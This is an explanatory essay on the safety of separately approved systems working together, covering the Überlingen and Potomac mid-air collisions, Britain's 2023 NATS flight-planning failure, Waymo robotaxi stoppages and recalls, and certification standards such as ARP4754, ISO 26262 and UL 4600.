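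A fair test of pilots would surprise ordinary airline crews in a simulator with the failure and every alert it would really cause. If researchers randomly assigned 50 crews to the full set of alerts and 50 to the tail movement alone, they would very probably detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 60%. Such a trial could have tested Boeing's assumption before the aircraft carried passengers.

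Testing could not show that pilots are reliable enough to stand in for missing protection against a catastrophe. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and would destroy the aircraft if the crew did nothing. To meet the target of one catastrophe in a billion hours, crews may fail to recover only once in 10,000 such events. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 30,000 successes in a row, each with a different crew, because a crew can be surprised only once. Designers can still reasonably count on crews to make a rare catastrophe rarer.

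Remote assistance is easier to measure, because a computer can log every question and answer. For each one, engineers would need to work out what the car would have done without help, and then sort the cases. Here is an invented log of 10,000 questions:

| | Car alone would have acted correctly | Car alone would have acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant was right | 9,650 | 290 |
| Assistant was wrong | 50 | 10 |

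The assistants corrected 290 errors and introduced 50, so they reduced the total by 240. But if nearly all of the 290 would have made cars wait too long at a kerb, and some of the 50 made cars drive past school buses, the assistants could still have made the service more dangerous. The log would have to record how serious each error was as well as who made it.

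## What happens when separately approved systems share an airspace?

A crew can handle every failure on its own aircraft well and still collide with another aircraft. Safety in shared airspace depends on people who work for different airlines, armed forces and control centres, and who trained from different manuals. Regulators approve the aircraft, crews and control centres mostly one at a time. Several layers of protection keep aircraft apart, and each relies on assumptions about the others.

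### Four layers of separation

Route designers can provide the first layer of protection against collisions by putting different kinds of traffic on different paths. Air-traffic controllers then keep aircraft at least a minimum distance apart, typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising height over Europe. Near an airport in clear weather, a controller may instead make a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft responsible for staying clear of it. This is called *visual separation*, and it has no minimum distance. The last layer is onboard equipment, TCAS on most airliners.

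*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, explains how TCAS works without help from the ground. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and uses the replies to calculate when each aircraft will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") when that moment is about 48 seconds away. Pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft would pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units choose opposite directions. Pilots should respond within 5 seconds and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. In 30 seconds at that rate, each aircraft moves 750 feet, adding 1,500 feet of vertical separation.

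Pilots watching for other aircraft are a weaker safeguard against collisions than they may seem. Jennifer Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites a model of how soon pilots notice another aircraft in daylight without an alert. In that model, when two aircraft are closing at 120 knots, a pilot's chance of having seen the other aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before the collision, when they are about 740 metres apart. An aircraft on a collision course also hardly moves across the windscreen, so it attracts less attention than one that will miss.

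### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Zurich air traffic control was handling both. They were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. They collided, and all 71 people on the two planes died.

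One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic while his colleague rested, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, and their work had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup was faulty. The controller spent time trying to phone a small airport about a late Airbus, which he was handling on a second screen and a second radio frequency. Another control centre, in Karlsruhe, was alerted to the danger 128 seconds before the Boeing and the Tupolev collided. Its staff tried 11 times to phone Zurich and could not get through.

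The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the data stored in the Tupolev's TCAS.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advisories: Tupolev climb, Boeing descend. Both aircraft begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and wrongly places the Boeing to the Tupolev's right |
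| 22 | TCAS advisory: Boeing descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advisory: Tupolev climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If only one had done so, they would have passed about that far apart. The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, but the BFU concludes that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS advisories would also have worked if both crews had followed them. Rushby describes this kind of missing interaction, in which each of two protections works alone but not alongside the other.

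The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend seven seconds before TCAS advised them to climb, and they had already begun descending when the advisory came. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out twice that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Their manual described controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. The BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

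International rules did not settle this either. In a technical annex, ICAO warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but its procedures for pilots let them use their own judgement. After the crash, the German broadcaster DW reported that European officials considered TCAS advisories binding, while Russian officials expected pilots to weigh them against the controller's orders. Two crews with compatible equipment could therefore have conflicting instructions on whether to follow an advisory.

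The rules for controllers had a gap too. A controller was not supposed to change an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a resolution advisory, but this rule works only if the report arrives in time. The Boeing crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. At first the captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, and then the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency. When the report went out, the Airbus crew was calling on the other frequency.

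TCAS could reverse an advisory if a crew did the opposite, but only after the two aircraft had crossed in altitude and were more than 100 feet apart vertically. The Boeing and the Tupolev never met this condition because they descended at nearly the same altitude. The designers had not allowed for a crew that disobeyed an advisory while staying close to the other aircraft's altitude.

The BFU recommended in October 2002 that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO made this change in November 2003, which made pilots' responses more predictable. A later software version, TCAS 7.1, gives some protection when a crew still responds wrongly, because it can also reverse its advisories when two aircraft within 100 feet of each other keep moving in the same vertical direction. The European Union required it on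 new aircraft from 2012 and on existing ones by the end of 2015.

### Seventy-five feet over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided beside Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a published route, the airliner had clearance to land, and investigators found no mechanical failure that caused the collision. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to weaknesses in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management at the FAA and the Army.

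Helicopter Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac, underneath the path that airliners took to runway 33. Its ceiling there was 200 feet. According to Homendy, a helicopter flying over the bank at that height would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach. This is a preliminary finding that the final analysis repeats. The final analysis adds that the helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low. Together, these figures give:

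Airliner over the bank: 200 + 75 = 275 feet

Helicopter whose altimeter reads 200 feet: 200 + 100 = 300 feet

Gap between them: 275 − 300 = −25 feet

A helicopter whose crew thought it was at the ceiling could therefore be slightly above an airliner that was supposed to pass over it. The altimeter was working, but the several errors permitted in mechanical altimeters can add up to more than 100 feet. Investigators found the same discrepancy on three other helicopters from the same battalion. Army and FAA standards also allow pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended height, which could raise the helicopter in this example to 400 feet. The gap was even smaller farther west, where airliners are lower.

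The collision happened at about 278 feet, so the altimeter would have shown roughly 180. *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026) gives the reading as 200 feet. Either way, the crew had reason to think they were within the limit. If the altimeter had been exact and shown the same reading, they would have been about 80 to 100 feet lower and would probably have passed just underneath the airliner. That would still have been far too close, because the ordinary radar rules there required 500 feet of vertical separation or 1.5 miles of horizontal separation.

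The route left so little room because the FAA had not designed it to keep helicopters away from airliners. The FAA regarded helicopter routes as recommended paths that made traffic easier to manage. Tower controllers, or pilots watching for other aircraft, were supposed to keep aircraft apart. But three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners. Two of four airline pilots interviewed did not know the helicopter routes existed.

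### What the tower and the crews assumed

One controller was handling both the airliners and the helicopters that night. The tower had enough staff to divide the work, but the supervisor had kept the two positions combined. In the last two minutes, the controller's frequencies carried 29 transmissions, and he was soon responsible for 12 aircraft. With separate positions, one controller would have handled the seven airplanes and another the five helicopters.

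Arrivals were coming in too close together, so the controller asked the jet to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, a routine way to make room for departures. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter's crew about the jet and said it was "circling" to runway 33, but they did not hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. The instructor on board replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. He was looking through night-vision goggles at a cluster of lights from several approaching airplanes, and investigators think he probably mistook another airplane for the jet. Only 5–7% of northbound arrivals used runway 33, so he had good reason to expect the jet to be among those approaching runway 1.

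About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight, and the controller accepted this because visual separation normally worked. The jet's crew could hear the controller but not the helicopter, which used another frequency. If they were listening, what they heard suggested that the helicopter's crew could see and would avoid them.

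The table shows which parts of this arrangement worked within their own limits.

| Element | What happened | Did it work as intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter altimeter | Probably read about 100 feet low | Yes, the permitted errors can add up to this |
| Jet's TCAS | Gave a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory | Yes, it suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent |
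| Tower's conflict alert | Warned the controller about 26 seconds before the collision | Yes, but its many needless alerts made it less useful |
| Visual separation | The instructor reported traffic that he had probably not identified | No, a crew must identify the aircraft first |
| Controller's response | He questioned the helicopter but gave neither crew a proper safety alert | No, the rules called for an alert to both |
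| Review of the route | The FAA could not document the required annual reviews | No |

TCAS does not order manoeuvres below 900 feet because aircraft fly close together near airports, often under visual separation, and constant orders to climb would be a nuisance or a danger. But this limit removed the last safeguard where the others left the smallest margin. The jet was at about 450 feet, too low for such an order, when its traffic advisory sounded. The warning, "Traffic, traffic", did not indicate where to look, and the crew were trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone.

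Newer equipment could have helped. The jet lacked ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. With ADS-B In and an alerting system that used it, the crew could have heard an alert giving the helicopter's location 59 seconds before the collision. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but its transponder was still replying to radar. The investigators also simulated ACAS X, the successor to TCAS whose early neural-network prototype Bak and Tran tested. The airliner version would have given a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but it has the same 900-foot limit. When the investigators lowered that limit to 300 feet, the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. This result covers only one encounter, and the FAA would still need to determine how many needless climbs the lower limit would cause at busy airports.

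### Software that stopped itself

Britain's flight-planning software failed on 28 August 2023 in a way that shows how one component's safe response can disable a network, although the failure did not bring aircraft dangerously close together. NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's airspace, uses the software to process flight plans and pass the relevant parts to controllers. That morning the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two waypoints, or named positions, that shared the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France. Europe's central flight-planning system had accepted the plan as valid.

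To extract the British part of the route, NATS's software found where the flight would enter British airspace and then looked for where it would leave. The airline's original plan did not list the exit point, so the software searched for the next waypoint after it, DVL. It matched the DVL in North Dakota, which would have put the exit before the entry. The software could not resolve this contradiction, and its designers had made it stop in such cases to avoid sending controllers false data. A backup computer took over, ran the same software on the same plan and stopped too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

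NATS had about four hours of flight plans stored. After that, its staff could enter plans only by hand, which was much slower, so the company restricted the number of flights to keep controllers' work manageable. Engineers restored the software that afternoon, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

The software was safe in the sense that stopping protected controllers from bad data. But it could have given them the same protection by setting the one odd plan aside for a person to check and continuing with the rest, which would have affected only one flight. The backup would have helped if a computer had broken, but it ran the same program, so the same input stopped it too.

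### Could anyone have found these hazards beforehand?

The clearest warning in Washington was the near-miss data. Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar recorded 348 occasions when an airplane and a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 came within 500 feet of each other. Close encounters were concentrated around the place where the aircraft eventually collided. Of 523 helicopter flights examined on the northern part of Route 4, 260 had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. FAA software flagged 874 events near the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during the same period.

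These records were more useful for locating the danger than for measuring it. By the rule of three, about 350 such passes without a collision would still be compatible with a collision rate of about one in 115. Many of the passes involved ordinary visual separation, in which a pilot did see the other aircraft. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not easily tell whether Washington was worse than other airports. The Army did not routinely collect flight data from its helicopters, and the helicopter's brigade had no reports of near mid-air collisions on file.

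There was less earlier evidence of the danger before the Überlingen crash. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a near-collision in Japan in January 2001 between two airliners carrying 677 people. A trainee controller had given one crew an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. In Zurich, the controller on duty at the time of the crash had let two aircraft get too close in May 2001, also while working alone. His employer discussed the incident with him for 30 minutes and added a distance scale to the radar screens, but still let controllers work alone at night. In Britain, NATS's software had processed some 15 million flight plans over about five years without meeting the problem that later made it fail. That record could rule out only failures more frequent than about one in 5 million plans, or one every 20 months.

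Written contracts would have suited the British case. The central system guaranteed that a flight plan was valid under international rules, which do not require every waypoint code to be unique. NATS's software needed a stronger guarantee, that its search would always find the right waypoint. Engineers could also have looked for the problem as Rushby did with the self-checking pair, by having a program search all valid plans for one that stopped the software. They could then have found the fault without thinking of Devils Lake themselves.

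Contracts could also have exposed the trouble with Route 4. For the route to keep aircraft apart by height alone, the gap had to be at least as large as the errors:

75 feet ≥ 100 feet (altimeter) + 100 feet (pilot)

This is false, and the permitted errors were known long before the collision. But an engineer would have added them up only if somebody had claimed that the route provided separation, and the FAA made no such claim. A contract would have been most useful for showing that the helicopter pilots relied on a guarantee that nobody had given. It could not have ensured that a busy instructor looked before he said "in sight". Homendy attributes such replies to controllers and helicopter crews gradually coming to accept departures from the rules, so somebody would also have had to check what they did in practice.

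An STPA diagram would probably have been the quickest way to find the hazard at Überlingen. It would show the controller and TCAS both commanding the same crew, with no direct link between the controller and TCAS. An order to descend is plainly unsafe while TCAS is ordering a climb. In Washington, the diagram would include the tower supervisor and the FAA managers who approved the routes, so it could lead analysts to the combined positions and the missing reviews. They would still have to add up the heights separately. In Britain, analysts would have had to define mass cancellations as a loss before they started, because an analysis of collisions alone would count stopping the software as a success.

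All of these judgements benefit from hindsight. The altimeter tolerance was one figure in hundreds of pages of standards, and an analyst working before the collision would have had many other suspicious numbers to check. The data are also noisy. Homendy cites an estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts to controllers are needless, and the FAA's systems recorded airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other around the airport 390 times a month. It would be fairer to have teams using each approach rank hazards at other airports now, before the next accident. The FAA has already reviewed helicopter routes elsewhere for possible conflicts, so some of the material for this test exists.

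For Washington, though, some of the evidence predates the collision. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the recommendation in later years, but their managers did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because "hotspots" on its charts were for ground traffic. It removed that section of Route 4 from the chart in March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

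## What happens when a fleet of driverless cars meets a city?

City drivers depend on traffic lights to settle who goes first, with no equivalent of the tower controller who can tell a crew to wait or send it another way. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo was operating about 1,000 driverless taxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Many of them stopped at junctions, some in the middle, with their hazard lights blinking. One resident told Fortune that five were at the junction outside his apartment.

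Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it goes. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the street. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

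A backlog of requests to staff now looks like the better explanation, though it comes from Waymo itself. Before the company published its account, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network between the cars and the staff. Waymo does not give the number of requests, the number of staff or the longest wait. It also does not say how many cars got stuck, so we cannot calculate a success rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

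Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo's later account fits this reading. But the software determines how many requests the cars send, and staffing determines how many get a prompt answer, so the failure came from the combination of the two. In contract terms, the cars assumed a quick answer, which remote assistance could guarantee only while few cars needed help at once.

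### A thousand cars and ten staff

Some invented figures show how suddenly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send r requests an hour and that each request takes 20 seconds to answer. The number of staff needed to keep up is

1,000 × r × 20 / 3,600.

| Each car sends a request every | Requests per hour | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 500 | about 3 |
| 33 minutes | 1,800 | 10 |
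| 5 minutes | 12,000 | about 67 |

Ten staff would be more than enough on an ordinary day, when about three are busy. If a blackout caused each car to send a request every five minutes, 12,000 requests would come in an hour and the staff could answer only 1,800. The backlog would initially grow by 10,200 requests an hour.

The queue could not grow at that rate for long, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Ten staff release 30 cars a minute. If a moving car needs help again after five minutes on average, requests arrive as fast as staff answer them when 150 cars are moving. The other 850 are stopped in the street, and each waits about 28 minutes. About 735 cars would be stopped after the first ten minutes. Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave 700 cars stopped.

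Smaller outages might give no warning. If the lights failed around only 100 of the cars, those cars would send 1,200 requests an hour and the other 900 would send 450. Ten staff could handle all 1,650. With 120 cars affected, the staff would start to fall behind.

Koopman's advice to suspend the service early is sound, but in this example more than 500 cars would have stopped within five minutes. A manager who had to notice the problem and decide what to do would probably act too late. Software monitoring the queue could act sooner, for instance by keeping other cars out of the affected district.

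Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests and began updating its whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional outages and cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. With ten staff, the hypothetical fleet would keep moving if each car sent a request no more than once every 33 minutes. The drawback is that the cars lose a check that Waymo once considered a sensible precaution, and Waymo's account does not include how many mistakes the check had been catching.

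Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Stanford Center for Internet and Society). The third car in a line can't act on an answer until the first car has moved, so staff need to release the cars in the right order. Smith thinks this may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. He also speculates that poor sorting of requests could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. If he is right, hiring more people would be an expensive remedy. Suppose the cars in the invented fleet wait in groups of five, and one answer ("the lights are out, take turns") can release a whole group. The fleet would then need about 13 staff in the blackout instead of 67.

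### When stopping is the hazard

Driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when their software cannot work out what to do. This is usually a good rule for one car, since a stationary car is unlikely to run anybody over and other drivers can often go round it. But when hundreds of cars follow the rule at once, they can close a district to all traffic, including ambulances, even if every car is doing what its designers specified. In Rushby's terms, the missing requirement is that the fleet must not block the city. NATS's flight-planning software caused a similar problem when it protected controllers by shutting itself down.

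Smith wants the industry's standard for classifying automated cars to address this. Under that standard, a level 4 car must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition*, such as a safe stop, without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set minimum requirements for that condition. If a car waits for remote assistance in a busy lane, where a human driver would not stop, he thinks level 3 is arguably the right label. Changing the label would not clear stopped cars from the road, but it would make their dependence on remote staff harder to overlook.

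Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor, had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and roads blocked by automated vehicles. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation also recommended planning for emergencies. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that a blackout was "not an edge case" in California. An STPA that listed blocked streets as a hazard could have led analysts to consider how a power cut would affect the queue of requests to remote assistants.

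San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said the city had heard that Waymo cars were blocking some emergency vehicles during the blackout. He phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take the cars off the road. The city's transport and fire officials had already flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis standing in traffic before California approved the commercial service in August 2023.

*NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency service leaders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA, the federal regulator, that the driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, seemed to be "backsliding". They described cars that froze on active roads and broke traffic rules. NHTSA then told robotaxi companies in July 2026 to attend meetings by the end of the month and bring solutions.

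These officials see the problem firsthand, but their reports do not give a rate. If a fleet doubles and each car behaves as before, fire crews will meet twice as many stopped cars and could reasonably feel that the cars are getting worse. Determining whether the cars are worse or just more numerous would require a record of how many emergency journeys robotaxis delayed, for how long, and how many cars were nearby. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars by the time of the blackout, but that training probably helps a crew more with one stopped car than with a street full of them.

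Making cars clear the way more readily can also go wrong, as it did with the school buses.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

A software fault can also put several cars in the same dangerous place, even when each one is moving normally. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, is the source for the dates up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cover the autumn and draw on the later recall report, 26E086.

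| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or work zones | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars detect and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, between cones | Restricted freeway driving again, then put new software on all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June |
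| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three, into lanes marked off with cones | Withdrew from freeways and recalled 4,488 cars |

The 13 entries in the spring happened on only three days. A closure can last for hours, and cars that share software tend to make the same mistakes, so statistically the entries are closer to three independent events than to 13.

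Waymo said the May entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes are both sensible goals, but the first could send a car between the cones when the two conflict. The June remedy changed the priorities, improved how the software recognises construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also allowed more remote assistance for cars that had already entered, which gives the staff another kind of request to answer.

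Waymo changed something after each group of entries, but more entries followed, so the changes clearly did not remove the hazard. They may still have helped. The Phoenix cars missed signs on the ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones, and the fleet grew by about a sixth between the two recalls. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate of entries went up or down without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

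On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways without waiting for a rate. Its spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where people were working. The DMV described three cars entering a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that incident to 5 November, so these may not be the three cars that the recall report lists on 9 November.

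The order became public on 17 November. Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside the DMV's authority, and filed the recall on 19 November. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy.

Waymo says that none of the autumn entries caused a collision or an injury. By the calculation used earlier for cities, 11 entries without a collision are compatible with an underlying collision rate of up to 24% per entry. People on foot in a closed lane have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so the DMV had good reason not to wait for a larger sample.

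### Police who replace the rules

The DMV's order also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a *traffic break*. In this manoeuvre, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that somebody can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because he could guess what the officer wanted. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder to get past before police blocked it.

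Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then temporarily had its view of the officer blocked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers says the fault was that cars did not stay stopped. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a lorry assumes that the last signal still applies. Uber's software in Tempe had a comparable weakness because it discarded an object's earlier positions.

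Besides remembering the officer's signal, the software needs a way to tell when it has lapsed. Otherwise, a car that keeps obeying the last signal after the officer has gone home will block the junction. Hogan also points out that the person waving cars through a red light may not be a police officer. Depending on the situation, a car can be dangerous because it obeys too readily or too reluctantly.

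These problems can occur together. The San Francisco blackout knocked out traffic lights, so police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. The cars later proved to handle hand signals badly.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo answers that it can correct a whole fleet at once. Nobody could change the habits of thousands of human drivers that way. Waymo had finished the hand-signal update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. It also updated its cars in the spring, after finding that they might slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads. The flooding recall covered 3,791 cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. According to an NHTSA letter, every affected car had tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April, more than two weeks before the recall report.

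This advantage is most useful when the company can withdraw the cars from conditions they handle badly. For example, robotaxis can avoid freeways and still carry passengers on ordinary streets. A blackout is harder to handle because the cars are already on the road when the traffic signals go dark, and they need somewhere to park. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to depots in waves.

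Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals, and the city had advised residents to stay at home. Human drivers certainly added to the jams, so Waymo should not get all the blame. But the company's usual evidence, that its cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets, does not measure blocked roads and leaves out freeways. A comparison under the same conditions would use recordings from the dark junctions to measure how long human drivers and Waymo cars each took to cross, and how often each crashed. The 7,000 crossings are too few to compare crash rates. Even if none ended in a crash, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the crash rate at about one in 2,300 crossings, and human drivers probably do much better than that.

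The DMV has set no date for the cars to return to freeways. It first wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering any.

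## Who must show that the combination is safe?

Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into closed lanes before California's DMV made the company prove that they could handle freeways. An aircraft manufacturer must show that the whole design meets the safety rules before the aircraft carries passengers. The aviation authority then issues a *type certificate* covering every aircraft built to that design.

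### Whole aircraft and reusable evidence

Authorities approve whole aircraft because the worst hazards, such as losing control in flight, depend on how the parts fit together. Engines and propellers also have their own type certificates, and the US engine rules divide the work between the engine's maker and the aircraft's maker. They list seven effects that the engine's maker must make extremely rare, including uncontrolled fire and fragments breaking out of the casing. But they class a complete loss of thrust as minor, because the aircraft's maker must show separately that the aircraft can cope with a stopped engine.

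Makers of smaller parts also want to reuse their evidence. DO-297, the guidance for shared computers on aircraft, lets them do this in stages. One supplier shows that a computer module works within stated limits on power, cooling and memory. Another shows the same for a program that runs on the module. An integrator then tests the computer with all its programs running, and the aircraft's maker tests it on the aircraft. The authority can accept the evidence at each stage, and partitioning helps keep evidence about one program valid when another changes.

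Suppliers can submit the same evidence for the next aircraft, but someone must show that the new aircraft stays within the limits the suppliers set. Accepting a module doesn't give anyone permission to fly it. Only the aircraft receives the type certificate, and the company that applies for it is responsible for whatever the suppliers' evidence leaves out.

ARP4754, the industry's guidance on developing aircraft systems, describes how to divide safety requirements among the parts. Engineers start with the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed. They give each function a level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The level determines how rigorous the development must be. Engineers use these levels to set levels for the systems and software, then gather evidence from the parts up to the whole aircraft. A wrong judgement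 at the start therefore affects everything below it. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS would ordinarily correspond to level C.

The design can also change a component's level. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes pairing a complex function at level C with a simple monitor at level A. A neural network on its own would have to meet the whole safety requirement. Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to calculate how often such a network fails, and they think a design that relies on one alone is unlikely to be acceptable where the safety requirements are more than minimal. Developers of end-to-end driving systems have chosen much the same design for cars.

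### Parts designed before anyone has chosen the car

In the European Union, an authority approves each type of car before sale. US manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect. Neither system specifies how suppliers and car makers should divide the work of showing that the combination is safe, so the industry relies largely on voluntary standards.

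ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. Suppliers often develop a part before they know which car will use it, and the standard calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car and develops the part to match. The integrator, usually the car maker, must check each assumption against the real car. If one is wrong, somebody has to change the car or the part.

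Imagine a pedestrian detector whose supplier assumed that the camera would be 1.4 metres above the road. A van maker mounts it at 2.4 metres. If the camera's view extends 20 degrees below the horizontal, a child one metre tall disappears from the picture when she is closer to the camera than

(2.4 − 1.0) / tan 20° ≈ 3.8 metres.

At the height the supplier assumed, she would disappear from view only within 1.1 metres. The detector works as well as before, and only the van maker can find the problem. To do so, it needs to know the supplier's assumed height.

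Nothing in the van is faulty, so the hazard falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers foreseeable misuse and designs that work as intended but are inadequate for some situations. Uber's software in Tempe had this kind of inadequacy, because it could not label someone as a pedestrian away from a crossing. Under ISO 21448, engineers reduce known hazards and search for others by analysis and testing. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, since no search can show that every hazard has been found.

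### From a detector's score to a safe city

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a complete *safety case*, which consists of claims, the evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. The standard, whose main author was Koopman, has long lists of topics to address but does not set a pass mark or a required number of test miles.

Suppose a company wants to run 500 driverless taxis in a foggy, hilly city. Its safety case might include these claims:

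| Claim | Can the detector's test show it? | What other evidence does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector finds 99% of pedestrians in the test pictures | Yes | None |
| 2. It does as well in this city | No | Pictures from the city, and how often it has fog and glare |
| 3. The car notices each pedestrian in time | No | How long misses last, and the delays in the tracker and planner |
| 4. The car avoids hitting her | No | Tests of brakes, tyres and steering on the city's roads |
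| 5. Avoiding her does not cause another crash | No | How the drivers behind react |
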